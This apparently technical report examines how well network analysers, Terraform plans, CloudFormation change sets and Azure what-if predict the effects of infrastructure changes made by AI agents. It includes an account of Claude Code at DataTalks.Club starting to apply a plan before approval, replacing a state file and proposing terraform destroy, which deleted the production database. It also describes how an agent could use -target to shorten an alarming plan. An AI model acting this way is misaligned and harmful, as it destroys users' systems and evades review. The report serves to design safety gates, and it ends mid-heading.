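Configuration analysis is better at finding this fault because it follows a separate simulated packet to each server and would find the firewall rule. It is also better when a network has several equally good routes to the destination, because it lists them all, while each probe takes one at random. Google does not adjust the number of probes to the number of paths, so larger networks are more likely to have paths that no probe takes.

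Google's network also drops the probes before they reach the destination machine's operating system, so that the test doesn't disturb the machine. The probes therefore can't show whether the database program is running or whether the machine's own firewall would reject the connection.

### When probes and configuration analysis disagree

Timing is a common reason for configuration analysis and live probes to disagree. Configuration analysis takes between 20 and 120 seconds to pick up a change, and up to 15 minutes for Google's Kubernetes service, according to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot Connectivity Tests*. Live probes usually reflect a new firewall rule right away. If an agent opens a port and tests it ten seconds later, the probes may get through while the analysis still returns "unreachable". A person would probably wait and try again, but an agent that trusted the analysis might add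 a second, broader rule to fix a problem that no longer existed.

The delay is more dangerous when the agent closes a port. A configuration analysis run immediately afterwards could still return "reachable", and the agent might then remove other rules that the service needs.

If the configuration analysis finds a path but every probe fails, the cause may be a fault in Google's network, or a change that the control plane has stored but not yet delivered to every machine. Google suggests testing again after five minutes. If only some probes fail, one of the machines may be exceeding its bandwidth limit. In both cases the configuration may be correct, in which case an agent would not fix the problem by editing firewall rules.

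Sometimes both tests pass and the application still fails. The machine's own firewall may be blocking the traffic, or the application's packets may take a different route from the probes. Replies may also be getting lost, which the probes wouldn't detect because they measure only one direction.

Azure also has a live tool, connection troubleshoot, which sends up to 100 probes. Microsoft says it can detect traffic blocked by a firewall on the machine itself, a failure to look up the destination's name, and a port on which no program is listening. The network verifier would miss all three, so on Azure it makes sense to use the verifier to find configuration errors and connection troubleshoot to test the result.

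Reachability Analyzer doesn't send live probes, so on AWS the agent has to run its own test. An answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, compares the analysis with netcat, a program that tries to open a connection and fails if nothing is listening on the port. After change (c), the agent could run netcat from one of the "reports" pods. A successful connection would show that packets can travel in both directions, that no network policy blocks that pod, and that a program accepts connections on port 5432. The service could still fail to log in to the database if its password were wrong.

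## Can a network change be tested before it is made?

Engineers can test a network change before making it, but usually not with the analysers from AWS, Azure and Google, which read the configuration already in place. For change (c), which opens the database's port to the "reports" service, an agent can run one of these tools beforehand to get a baseline and afterwards to confirm the result. But it can't enter the new rule in advance to see what effect it would have.

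Forecasting the effect of a network change requires a tool that accepts a configuration before it is deployed. Batfish, an open-source program that Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) describe in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, can do this. It models AWS's virtual networks as well as physical routers, and Oracle uses it as the engine of its own cloud network analyser. For change (c), an agent could export the network's settings, add the new rule to a copy, and compare the two versions in Batfish.

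This forecast is fairly easy because a security group rule specifies which packets it lets in. Routing changes are harder to predict. In a large network, routers exchange information about which addresses they can reach, often through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and each router chooses among the routes it receives. No configuration file lists the final paths, and an edit to one router can move traffic on many others. Most of the evidence about forecasts comes from these networks.

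### How Batfish builds a forecast

Batfish works in four steps:

1. **Read the files.** Every manufacturer has its own configuration language, so Batfish translates each router's file into a common format.
2. **Compute the routes.** It simulates the routers exchanging routes, round after round, until no routing table changes. The user supplies what the files don't contain, such as which links are up and which routes neighbouring networks announce.
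3. **Follow the packets.** It works out where packets would go under those tables and checks a requirement, for example that nothing from A can reach B.
4. **Explain any violation.** It shows a packet that breaks the requirement next to one that doesn't. If the two differ only in their source port, the port is probably the problem.

In the third step, Batfish follows whole sets of packets at once. In an example from Brown and colleagues, a router called R1 sends traffic for one block of addresses, 10.0.3.0/24, out through an interface with a filter that allows only SSH, a protocol for remote logins that normally uses port 22. The set shrinks as it moves through the router:

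```
Arriving at R1:               all TCP packets
After R1's forwarding table:  TCP packets to 10.0.3.0/24
After the interface filter:   TCP packets to 10.0.3.0/24 on port 22
```

Batfish stores each set of packets as a compact logical formula, so a set of billions need not take more work than a set of ten. To predict a change's effect, it runs the first two steps on the old and new configurations, then looks for every packet whose path differs.

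The largest network Brown and colleagues tested had 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes. Batfish could read the files, compute the routes and answer 100 questions about the network in five minutes on a laptop. They describe an engineer who planned to change how a network connected to its provider and expected to edit two routers. After several rounds with Batfish, the engineer found that the change needed edits to ten.

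The simulation can also create problems that the real network doesn't have. Suppose two border routers each prefer the other's route to the outside. If they always update at exactly the same time, they switch to each other's routes, withdraw their own, switch back, and repeat the cycle forever. Real routers are unlikely to stay synchronized like this. Batfish avoids the loop by never letting neighbouring routers exchange routes at the same moment, which also makes its results repeatable. However, a real network of this design can settle into either of two states, depending on which router receives the outside route first, and Batfish returns only one of them.

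### Checking that nothing else changed

A before-and-after comparison produces a list of differences, and somebody has to decide which are intended. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Network Verification*, report that on one large cloud provider's backbone these lists ranged from tens of entries to more than 10,000, and that an experienced engineer could check only tens a day.

They describe a change that was meant to keep traffic between regions A and D from passing through region B. It took the engineers three weeks and four attempts:

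- The first attempt had no effect, because routers in region B advertised their routes with a high preference that the engineers for region A didn't know about.
- The second moved the traffic, but a typo also rerouted some unrelated traffic. The engineers found this in a list of 46 differences and overlooked another mistake, which was that the moved traffic now took a detour back through region B.
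- The third corrected the typo, and the engineers then noticed the detour.
- The fourth worked.

Xu and colleagues built a tool called Rela to make this check automatic. The engineer writes down what should change and states that everything else should stay the same. In plain words, the specification for this change is as follows, where A1, D1 and so on are groups of routers:

```
Traffic from A1 to D1:  use the path A1-A2-A3-D1
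                        keep the old route before A1 and after D1
All other traffic:      keep the old path
```

Rela applies these rules to the old paths to get the expected ones, then compares them with the simulated new paths. Any path in only one of the two sets is a violation. When Xu and colleagues ran Rela on the second attempt, it reported both mistakes at once, with 15 violations among the traffic that should have moved and 24 among the traffic that should have stayed.

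It is easy to forget the rule that other traffic must stay unchanged. Alibaba checks changes to the network between its data centres with a system called Hoyan. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an operator who specified the intended effects of a change correctly but left that rule out. Hoyan passed the change, which then altered other routes on the live network, and the company had to roll it back. Hoyan now adds the rule by default.

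In another case, an operator wanted to send traffic for a list of IPv6 addresses through a different internet provider, but typed `ip-prefix` instead of `ipv6-prefix`. On that manufacturer's routers, this applied the policy to every IPv6 address. The check of the intended effect passed because the listed addresses moved as planned in the simulation. But Hoyan also simulates how much traffic each link carries, and it predicted an overload. The operator then added a requirement that no other routes change, and Hoyan identified the routes that would have moved by mistake.

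An agent should therefore start from the requirement that nothing changes and add only the exceptions it needs. Often it will need none, since half of the high-risk changes that Xu and colleagues examined, such as tidying up a routing policy, were not supposed to move any traffic.

Xu and colleagues' data covered every high-risk change to the backbone from June 2023 to January 2024. Rela could fully express the intended paths for 97% of them and checked 80% within 20 minutes, although simulating the two versions of the network took another 140 minutes. These results show that the method is practical, but not how many mistakes it would have caught, because the researchers no longer had the historical network states and ran every specification on one recent snapshot.

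The comparison also covered only traffic that had crossed the network in the previous hour. A check made at noon could miss that a nightly backup job would lose its route. Replaying access logs has the same weakness, but covers a much longer period.

### How accurate are the simulated routes?

The results from Batfish and Rela are only as accurate as the simulated routes. Brown and colleagues found that most of their simulation errors came from router behaviour that the manufacturers had not documented. Differences between versions of router software, which people often blame for such errors, rarely caused them problems. For example, a configuration may apply a policy to a neighbour's routes without defining that policy. The router could then accept all the routes or none of them, and the manufacturer doesn't document which.

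Brown and colleagues look for such cases by building small test networks from real router software, including deliberate oddities, and comparing the results with Batfish's every day. They give no error rate, but cite the low number of modelling problems users report. This is weak evidence, because a user who gets a wrong "safe" result may never notice.

*Metha* (Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues, 2021) tests for these silent errors. It generates valid configurations, loads each one into both a verification tool and real router software, and compares the routing tables. There are too many possible configurations to test them all, so Metha tests each setting at its lowest value, its highest and one in between, and covers every pair of settings. When the tables differ, it tries smaller and smaller sets of commands until it finds the few that cause the error.

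Metha found 62 bugs in three tools: 29 in Batfish, 30 in NV and 3 in C-BGP. The developers of Batfish and NV confirmed all the bugs in their tools. Only 10 bugs caused a crash, and the other 52 silently produced wrong routes.

One of the Batfish bugs could hide a security hole. In the example, a company wants to isolate one zone of its network but has forgotten the filter on another zone's router. That router also has a command, left over from an earlier configuration, to advertise a combined route for a large range of addresses. Batfish wrongly modeled this command as discarding all traffic to the range, so it reported the zone as isolated. The real router did not discard the traffic, which got through to the zone.

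The number of bugs doesn't give an error rate for any real network, since Metha is designed to test unusual combinations. However, one or two commands were enough to expose each bug, and several involved common features, so an ordinary network could easily trigger one.

Alibaba has measured Hoyan's accuracy on its own network. Ye, Yu and colleagues report in *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (2020) that before Hoyan took account of differences between manufacturers' routers, its results for 79% of address blocks were less than 60% accurate. For example, the command `remove-private-AS` deletes certain network numbers from a route's history. One manufacturer's routers delete all of them, while another's stop at the first number of a different kind. A few such differences can make many results wrong, because each router passes its routes on to others. After the team found and modelled these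 differences, accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

That is an impressive result, but it applies to the network before the change. Hoyan finds its own errors by comparing simulated routes with live ones, so, as Birkner and colleagues point out, it can catch only errors that the network's existing configurations trigger. If a proposed change contains a command that no router in the network has used before, the forecast is probably less accurate than the daily comparison suggests.

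The later account by Yuan and colleagues lists the causes of the inaccuracies that Alibaba found between September 2022 and March 2023:

| Cause | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Wrong monitoring data, such as missing routes or an outdated map of the network | 54% |
| Mistakes in preparing that data for the simulation | 19% |
| Mistakes in the simulation itself | 19% |
| Unknown | 8% |

Most of the problems arose before the simulation started. Even a perfect model of every router would have produced wrong forecasts from these inputs.

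Yuan and colleagues also report that misconfiguration's share of Alibaba's network incidents has fallen from 56% to 5%. They credit Hoyan for much of the drop, which is the best evidence that forecasts prevent outages in practice. But the share also depends on how many incidents had other causes, and Alibaba may have improved its procedures in other ways over those years.

About a sixth of the risks that Hoyan found in 2024 were old mistakes that a new change would have triggered. In one case, operators planned to move traffic onto a new network by deleting a blocking rule from two routers. Somebody had earlier forgotten to install a second rule on one of them, which did no harm while the blocking rule was in place. The plan itself was correct, so someone reviewing it would have had no reason to object. Hoyan's simulation of the whole network showed that the deletion would overload a link.

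Alibaba has a large team to maintain its model, but other companies may find that no existing model fits their network. *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tried Batfish on 1,500 of Google's router configurations, and it failed to read any of them because they used features it doesn't support. That result is hard to dismiss, even though the paper argues for an alternative. The paper also surveyed 30 network engineers and found that only 30% had ever tried to use network verification, but this is weaker evidence because the sample came from online forums and personal contacts.

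Partial failures are more dangerous because Batfish still produces a forecast. When Krentsel and colleagues simplified some configurations to between 62 and 82 lines each, Batfish didn't recognise about 40 lines per file. Some of these only controlled features such as indicator lights, but others affected how the router forwards traffic. A gate should therefore check the unrecognised lines as well as the forecast.

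### Running the real router software

Emulation runs the router manufacturers' own software on ordinary servers and connects the copies with virtual links, so it doesn't need a model of each router. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes Microsoft's well-known emulation system. Microsoft says the system connects the virtual devices exactly as in the production network, so that engineers can try out planned changes and failures.

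Krentsel and colleagues replace Batfish's simulated routers with emulated ones and keep its search of all possible packets. They start the router software in a Kubernetes cluster, load the configurations and feed in recorded routes from neighbouring networks. When the forwarding tables stop changing, they copy the tables into Batfish for the search.

Using the real router software removes the errors that come from misreading a configuration file or misjudging a manufacturer's undocumented behaviour. In one test with three routers connected in a line, Batfish's own model predicted that packets from the second router to the first would be lost, but the real software delivered them. The configuration gave a port its address one line before declaring it a routed port, and Batfish ignored the address because its model required the reverse order.

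Emulation can also reveal bugs in the router software. On Google's network, one manufacturer's router once sent an unusual but valid BGP message that crashed another manufacturer's routing program and caused a partial outage. A model of how routers should behave would not have predicted the crash.

The cost of emulating a network has come down. In 2020, Ye and colleagues cited $100 an hour to emulate one data centre, and they could not get suitable software from all of Alibaba's suppliers. By 2025, every major manufacturer offered it, according to Krentsel and colleagues, who ran up to 60 small routers on a single server and 1,000 on a cluster of 17 machines. Their copy of 30 routers from Google's network, with full configurations and millions of routes, took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three more to settle.

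A company can save money by copying only part of its network for a test, but it then has to decide which part to copy. Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, who built an emulator called Crescent for ByteDance, studied the company's past incidents and found that a safe boundary for the copy is hard to identify. If the copy leaves out a router that the change would affect, the change can pass the test and still fail on the real network.

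Several kinds of failure remain out of reach even with a full copy:

- **Hardware faults.** Google once had a router whose memory chips did not receive the forwarding entries that its software had computed. The emulated router has no such chips.
- **Timing.** Some results depend on which message arrives first, and one run shows only one outcome. Repeating the run helps, but some bugs appear only after a router has been running for a long time.
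- **Real traffic.** The copy doesn't carry the production network's load, so it is a poor guide to delays and congestion.
- **Wrong inputs.** An emulator needs the same map of the network and the same outside routes as a simulator. It would not have fixed the largest group of problems in Alibaba's list.

Models are also much better at questions about many possible failures. Ye and colleagues give an example with four routers. Router A holds a block of addresses and connects to C directly over link 1, or through B over links 2 and 3. Router D connects only to C, over link 4. As Hoyan simulates the routes, it records which links each one depends on. For D, the result simplifies to:

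```
D has a route  if  link 4 is up
                   AND (link 1 is up OR links 2 and 3 are both up)
```

A single simulation therefore shows that D is cut off if link 4 fails, and that if link 4 stays up, at least two other links must fail to cut D off. An emulator has to run each combination of failures separately. Alibaba's network had on the order of 1,000 links in 2020, so there were about half a million possible pairs of failed links.

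Change (c) can't be emulated this way, because AWS doesn't release the software behind its virtual networks. The nearest substitute is a second virtual network with the same subnets, route tables and security groups. An agent can build one from the company's infrastructure-as-code files, add the new rule there, and open a real connection to a test database. The test uses AWS's actual control plane and data plane, so the remaining risk is that the copy differs from production, for example because someone edited the production rules by hand.

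Alibaba's operators rerun Hoyan after a change and compare the simulated network with the live one. The simulation has to finish within minutes so that they can roll the change back if the two differ.

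## How often does a change that passes its checks still fail on deployment?

Building a test copy of a network from infrastructure-as-code files is a deployment, and it can fail even when the files have passed every check. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had language models write such files and then deployed them to AWS. Of the files that passed the syntax checks, 42.7% failed to deploy. The models date from early 2025 or before and were writing whole systems from scratch, so the rate for a small edit to a running system is probably much lower. But cloud providers enforce many rules that the checking tools don't contain, and these can make small edits fail too.

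### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform, from the company HashiCorp, works from configuration files and a *state file*, which records the real objects that Terraform manages. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes three steps:

1. Read the current settings of the recorded objects from the cloud and update the record. This is the *refresh*.
2. Compare the configuration with the updated record.
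3. List the actions that would make the real objects match the configuration.

The state file links each declared resource to a real object, as HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains. The plan therefore depends on what the state file contains:

| In the configuration | In the state file | In the cloud | What the plan lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same settings | Nothing |
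| Yes | Yes | Yes, with different settings | An update or a replacement |
| No | Yes | Yes | A deletion |
| Yes | No | No | A creation |
| Yes | No | Yes | A creation, although the object already exists |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing |

If an existing database is missing from the state file, the plan lists it as new. If somebody created a database by hand and never added it to Terraform, the plan doesn't mention it.

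Some values don't exist until deployment. Suppose that for change (c), which opens the database's port to the "reports" service, the agent also creates a new security group for the service. In simplified form, the plan would be:

```
+ aws_security_group.reports
    name = "reports"
    id   = (known after apply)

+ aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule.db
    from_port                    = 5432
    to_port                      = 5432
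    referenced_security_group_id = (known after apply)

Plan: 2 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy.
```

AWS assigns the group's identifier when it creates the group, so the plan can't include it. HashiCorp calls such values *unknown*. A reviewer can see from the plan that the rule opens port 5432, but not which group it lets in. If the agent had referred to a different new group by mistake, the plan's lines for the rule would look the same. The configuration file shows which group the rule refers to, so a reviewer needs to read both the file and the plan.

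An agent can also make a plan less reliable through the options it chooses. The `-refresh=false` option makes Terraform skip the refresh, and HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. The `-target` option limits the plan to the chosen resources and whatever they depend on. An agent could use it to shorten an alarming plan, but the differences left out of the plan would still exist.

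Even a complete plan leaves out many of the provider's limits. johnoct (2026), an engineer's blog, points out that Terraform doesn't check AWS's service limits or the maximum size of a policy. For example, change (a) gives the "reports" role permission to read a storage bucket. If the role's policy is already close to the maximum size, the plan could list an ordinary update that AWS then rejects.

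### How CloudFormation and Azure compare

CloudFormation is AWS's infrastructure-as-code service. A *template* describes a group of resources called a *stack*, and a *change set* previews an update to the stack. Azure calls its preview *what-if*. The table draws on the providers' guides, including AWS's *Example change sets for CloudFormation stacks*.

| | Terraform plan | CloudFormation change set | Azure what-if |
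|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the new files with | The state file, after a refresh | The last deployed template; some change sets also read the live resources | The live resources |
| Shows a value it can't work out as | "(known after apply)" | A "Dynamic" evaluation | The unevaluated expression |
| Also checks | The format of each resource's settings | Six common causes of failure, four of them only as warnings | Resource definitions, availability and permissions |

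A standard change set doesn't account for *drift*, a difference between the recorded and actual state of a system. Suppose a template specifies two servers, an engineer has manually raised the number to eight, and an agent edits the template to specify four. The change set would show an increase from two to four, but the update would cut the number from eight to four. Terraform would show that cut because it refreshes its record first.

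In November 2025, AWS introduced drift-aware change sets, which also read the live settings (AWS, 2025). According to AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets*, executing one makes the whole stack match its template again, including resources that the new template didn't alter. This could undo change (c) if a separate stack adds the rule for port 5432 to the database's security group. A drift-aware change set for the group's own stack treats that rule as drift and can remove it. The preview shows the removal, but a reviewer who expects a small, unrelated edit may not look for it.

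AWS (2025) launched CloudFormation's validation with three checks, and AWS's *Validate stack deployments* now lists six. Only the checks for invalid properties and for names already in use can block a deployment. The others, including the one for service quotas, run only during the creation of a change set and only produce warnings. A gate that looks only for the status "FAILED" would therefore pass a deployment that exceeds a quota, and an agent that updates the stack directly wouldn't get the warning. The checks also skip many resource types, including `AWS::IAM::Policy`, which an agent might well use for change (a). AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* states that a change set doesn't guarantee a successful update.

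Azure's what-if produces many false alarms. Microsoft's guide *Bicep What-If* explains that the tool can list a property as deleted when Azure will set it to its default value. The tool also reports a change to any property that uses the `reference` function, because it compares the current value with an expression that it hasn't evaluated. Microsoft calls these errors "noise". Reviewers who see false deletions every day will probably start to skip over real ones too.

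What-if also omits resources that a nested deployment loads through a template link, and in rare cases it skips a whole module. Versions of the command-line tool before 2.75.0 give no message when they skip a module. If a deployment has more than 500 nested templates or takes more than five minutes to expand, what-if marks the remaining resources "Ignore". It uses the same label for resources that the deployment won't touch, so an agent could mistake unanalysed resources for unaffected ones.

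The summary line can mislead as well. In Microsoft's example, the new file omits one of a virtual network's two subnets. The details show the deletion, but the summary reads "Resource changes: 1 to modify", because the file defines subnets as properties of the network, not as separate resources. A gate that counts deleted resources would therefore miss this deletion.

### Finding the rules that a plan leaves out

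A plan can list every action accurately and still describe a system that the provider won't accept. Azure, for example, requires a virtual machine and its network card to be in the same region. If the files put them in different regions, Terraform accepts the files because both regions are valid, and the deployment fails when Azure receives the request.

Providers document many such rules poorly. Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, built a tool called Zodiac to find them automatically for 52 types of Azure resource:

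1. **Collect examples.** Zodiac started with 26,000 public code repositories, which yielded about 6,000 usable Terraform projects.
2. **Propose rules.** It looked for patterns that fit 84 templates, such as "if A connects to B, some setting of A equals some setting of B". This produced about 9,800 candidates.
3. **Filter them.** It removed about 5,600 candidates with weak statistical support. It also used GPT-4 to suggest missing numbers, such as how many network cards each size of machine can have.
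4. **Test them on Azure.** For each remaining rule, it deployed a project that obeyed the rule and a nearly identical one that broke it. It accepted the rule if only the second deployment failed.

The filter in step 3 uses two quantities:

```
confidence = P(conclusion | condition)
lift       = P(conclusion | condition) / P(conclusion)
```

Suppose 95% of premium storage accounts use a certain setting, as do 95% of all storage accounts. Confidence is high, but the lift is exactly 1, so the data are not evidence that premium accounts require the setting.

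Step 4 is difficult because an edit that breaks one rule often breaks others. When the researchers ignored the other rules, the altered projects violated an average of 4.8 genuine rules besides the one under test, so they couldn't tell which violation made a deployment fail. Zodiac uses an SMT solver, the kind of program that also checks IAM policies, to find the smallest edit that breaks only the intended rule.

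This process produced 539 rules. Further tests and a manual review showed that 29 were wrong, which left 510. One of the wrong rules required every virtual machine to have a source image. Azure needs one when it creates the machine from an image but not when it attaches an existing disk, and the public examples almost never attached existing disks.

Terraform's own `validate` command caught very few violations. Qiu and colleagues ran it on about 500 projects that each broke a rule. It flagged 11.74% of them, mostly for unrelated syntax problems, and identified the actual violation in only about 4%. The rest of the failures appeared during deployment:

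| When the failure appeared | Share of failures | Example of a broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| In Terraform's Azure plugin, before it sent a request | 9.00% | A standard IP address must be static |
| While comparing the files with the cloud | 5.84% | A machine's disks need different names |
| When Azure received the request | 74.94% | Connected networks can't have overlapping addresses |
| While waiting for a slow resource | 7.79% | A firewall's subnet can't use delegation |
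| After the deployment had apparently succeeded | 2.43% | A subnet can have only one route table |

These shares come from projects that the researchers built to break rules, so they don't measure how often ordinary deployments fail. They do show that most violations surface only when the real API receives the request. The smallest group is arguably the worst for an agent, because Terraform reports no error. For example, if the files attach two route tables to a subnet, the second replaces the first.

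A late failure can also take much more work to fix than an early one. If two networks have overlapping addresses, Azure will create both networks and everything in them, then fail to connect them. Azure doesn't allow most direct changes to a network's address range, so fixing the mistake can mean destroying and recreating both networks. On average, a rule violation could force the owner to recreate up to seven types of resource and prevent the creation of six more.

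The best estimate of how common these mistakes are comes from the public projects, where Zodiac found violations in 85 of about 4,200, or 2%. That is probably an underestimate, because Zodiac kept only rules that most projects obeyed and would have discarded any that people often break. Four examples in the official documentation of Terraform's Azure plugin also broke the rules. An agent could reasonably have trusted and copied one of them, and its deployment would have failed.

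### Templates written by language models

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, directly measures the gap between passing checks and deploying successfully. In each of its 153 tasks, which together cover 58 AWS services, a model writes a CloudFormation template from a description. The researchers checked each template's format and syntax, then deployed it in a clean AWS account. If a template failed, they told the model which stage had failed, and later gave it the full error message, so it could try again.

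| Model | Deployed on the first attempt | Deployed within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 30.2% | 91.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 26.8% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 22.7% | 54.6% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 66.2% |

The first-attempt rates overstate the problem. The most common error, at nearly 15% of the total, was a template that required a value, such as the name of an existing network, without supplying one. A person deploying the template would normally type it in. Published templates also failed in the clean account. When the researchers assembled the benchmark from official samples and public code, 465 templates passed the syntax check, but only 200 remained after the deployment tests. Some of the others may have worked in accounts that already had the resources they needed.

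All six models are old, and current ones write much better code, so the first-attempt rates shouldn't be used to judge an agent in late 2026. Better models will break fewer of the providers' general rules. But a model can't learn from training data that a particular account has used up its quota or that somebody has already taken a bucket's name, so some failures will remain however good the model is.

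The improvement over ten attempts shows how useful error messages are. However, each attempt was a real deployment, and the researchers emptied the account between attempts. An agent that learns by trial and error on a production system may leave behind resources from failed attempts. CloudFormation can remove the resources of a failed deployment, but Terraform has no built-in rollback, so resources it created before the failure stay in place.

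A template can also deploy without an error and still give the user the wrong system. Zhang and colleagues compared the final templates for 51 of the tasks with a list of what each task required. On average, only 25.2% had all the required resources and settings. Many of the others would presumably have deployed successfully.

Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025), in *IaC Generation with LLMs*, found a similar gap in Terraform code. They classified the errors in 458 tasks by the stage at which the code failed and the kind of mistake that caused the failure. Their taxonomy has 15 patterns, including wrong facts, missing parts and failures to account for context. A plan exposes some of these much better than others. Terraform will reject an invented setting, but it can't detect that the model left out a backup the user wanted.

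In their experiments, 27.1% of the code the model wrote without help both passed the technical checks and matched the request. With structured documentation, 75.3% passed the checks but only 62.6% also matched the request, so about one in six results that passed did not do what was asked. The researchers used an emulator of AWS instead of the real service, so even the technical passes are weaker evidence than a successful deployment would be.

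They started from an earlier benchmark, IaC-Eval, and found that only 59% of its reference Terraform scripts, which were supposed to be correct, passed the plan stage. Low scores on such benchmarks may partly reflect outdated reference answers and missing packages.

The comparison between recorded and actual state can contain bugs. Nekrasov and colleagues describe a study of such bugs by Hassan and colleagues, who sorted 5,110 issues from Ansible, another infrastructure-as-code tool. The large number of issues shows that this step is hard to program correctly, but we can't use it to calculate how often a plan is wrong, because nobody counted the runs that worked. For most users, an incomplete state file is probably a bigger danger than a bug in the comparison.

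### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

On 26 February 2026, an AI agent destroyed the production system of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes what happened in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and later gave more details in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a second website on AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate, but to save a few dollars a month, he added the site to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform. He was also working on a new laptop and had forgotten that the state file was still on the old one.

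The agent ran `terraform plan`, which listed about a hundred resources to create. Grigorev expected five or six. The plan was a correct comparison with an empty state file, so it listed the whole existing platform as new. The number of resources was a clear warning, but only to someone who knew how many to expect. The plan would have passed a gate that blocked only deletions. Grigorev noticed the number, but he had turned off the agent's permission prompts, and the agent started applying the plan while he was thinking about it. He stopped it after it had created some duplicates.

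Grigorev then asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. It began doing this with individual AWS commands, which don't produce a Terraform plan. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it. He didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the one for the production platform.

When some of the duplicates were hard to delete, the agent proposed running `terraform destroy`, arguing that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this was reasonable and let the agent proceed. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the server cluster.

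A preview could have prevented this. Terraform can print a plan showing what a destroy command would delete, and the plan would have included the production database because the state file now contained it. Neither of Grigorev's accounts mentions anyone reading such a plan. His timeline refers to an "auto-approve" command, which makes Terraform proceed without asking for confirmation.

Fortune (2026) reports that a small setup mistake on the new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. That explains the duplicates but not the loss of the database. The laptop's original state file had no record of the production database, so `terraform destroy` would not have deleted it. The command could delete the database only after the agent restored the correct production record. A gate that checked only whether the state file was complete would have flagged the first plan,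 which looked harmless, and then allowed the command that deleted the database.

The automated backups disappeared along with the database. AWS had created them, not Terraform, so the destroy plan probably would not have listed them. AWS support found a hidden copy and restored it 24 hours later. One table held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. Grigorev has since moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and set up backups outside Terraform. He now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself.

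### What a gate can take from a plan

If the state file is accurate, a plan is good evidence of which operations Terraform will attempt on the resources it manages, but the provider may still reject those operations, and they may not be what the user wanted.

A gate can therefore compare the plan with an expectation written beforehand. For the new website, that could have been "about six creations, no deletions, nothing in the course platform". This would have stopped both the first plan and a destroy plan, and the gate would not have needed any of Azure's or AWS's rules. The gate should also check which state file the agent used and whether it set `-target` or `-refresh=false`.

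The approval should apply to a saved plan. `terraform plan -out` saves the plan to a file that `terraform apply` can execute. Without that file, `terraform apply` computes a new plan, which may differ from the approved one if the system has changed since. The file contains passwords and other sensitive values in plain text, even those that Terraform hides on screen, so the agent shouldn't attach it to a ticket.

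An agent that reads only the exit code can mistake a success for a failure, as with EC2's dry run. With `-detailed-exitcode`, Terraform returns 0 if there is nothing to change, 1 if there is an error, and 2 if the plan succeeds and contains changes.

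## What can change between the preview and the action?

Every preview describes the system as it was when the preview ran. If the system changes before the agent acts, a correct preview can lead to a harmful action.

Suppose change (c) has been made, so the database's security group has a narrow rule that lets in the "reports" service on port 5432. An older, broad rule lets in the whole virtual network on the same port. An agent and an engineer each notice that the service needs only one of these rules.

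| Time | What happens | Rules left for port 5432 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent deletes the broad rule from a copy of the configuration and confirms that "reports" could still contact the database | Broad and narrow |
| 10:02 | The engineer deletes the narrow rule, because the broad one already covers the service | Broad |
| 10:05 | The agent deletes the broad rule | None |

The agent was right at 10:00, and so was the engineer at 10:02, but "reports" can no longer open connections to its database. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. In the classic case, a privileged program checks that a user may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. In a production system, a colleague can cause the same problem by accident.

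### Four kinds of mismatch

The engineer's edit is an example of drift, because the live system no longer matches the one the agent previewed. For *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) interviewed a major cloud provider about why engineers change systems by hand. The reasons included fixing an outage quickly, trying out settings and adding logs while debugging. An agent responding to an alert is therefore likely to be working while engineers are making manual changes.

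The request can also differ from the one the agent previewed, as when `terraform apply` runs without a saved plan. HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, offers "speculative" plans that nobody can apply, so the user must start a new run. HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation* recommends approving such runs promptly, before they go stale. Even an identical request can have a different effect. If somebody uploads a new image under the name `reports:2.4` after the preview, a Deployment using that name may start a program that the agent never examined. The agent can avoid this by specifying the image by its *digest*, a fingerprint computed from its contents.

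A third mismatch arises when the preview and the action use different identities or environments. Some companies create Terraform plans with read-only credentials and apply them with more powerful ones. Terraform can't detect whether both sets of credentials belong to the same cloud account. The environment variable `TF_WORKSPACE` is another risk because it overrides the user's choice of state file. HashiCorp recommends it only for automation, since people working in a terminal forget they have set it and change the wrong system. An agent that keeps one terminal session open all day could make the same mistake.

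Finally, a change may take effect gradually. AWS copies each IAM change to many servers, and a server that hasn't received the change still applies the old policy. If an agent removes a permission and tests it a few seconds later, the request may succeed, and the agent may wrongly conclude that another policy grants the same access. After an agent adds a permission, one successful test doesn't guarantee that the next request will succeed, because that request may go to a server with the old policy. Waiting a few minutes makes the test more reliable but gives other people more time to change something.

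### Safe steps that are harmful together

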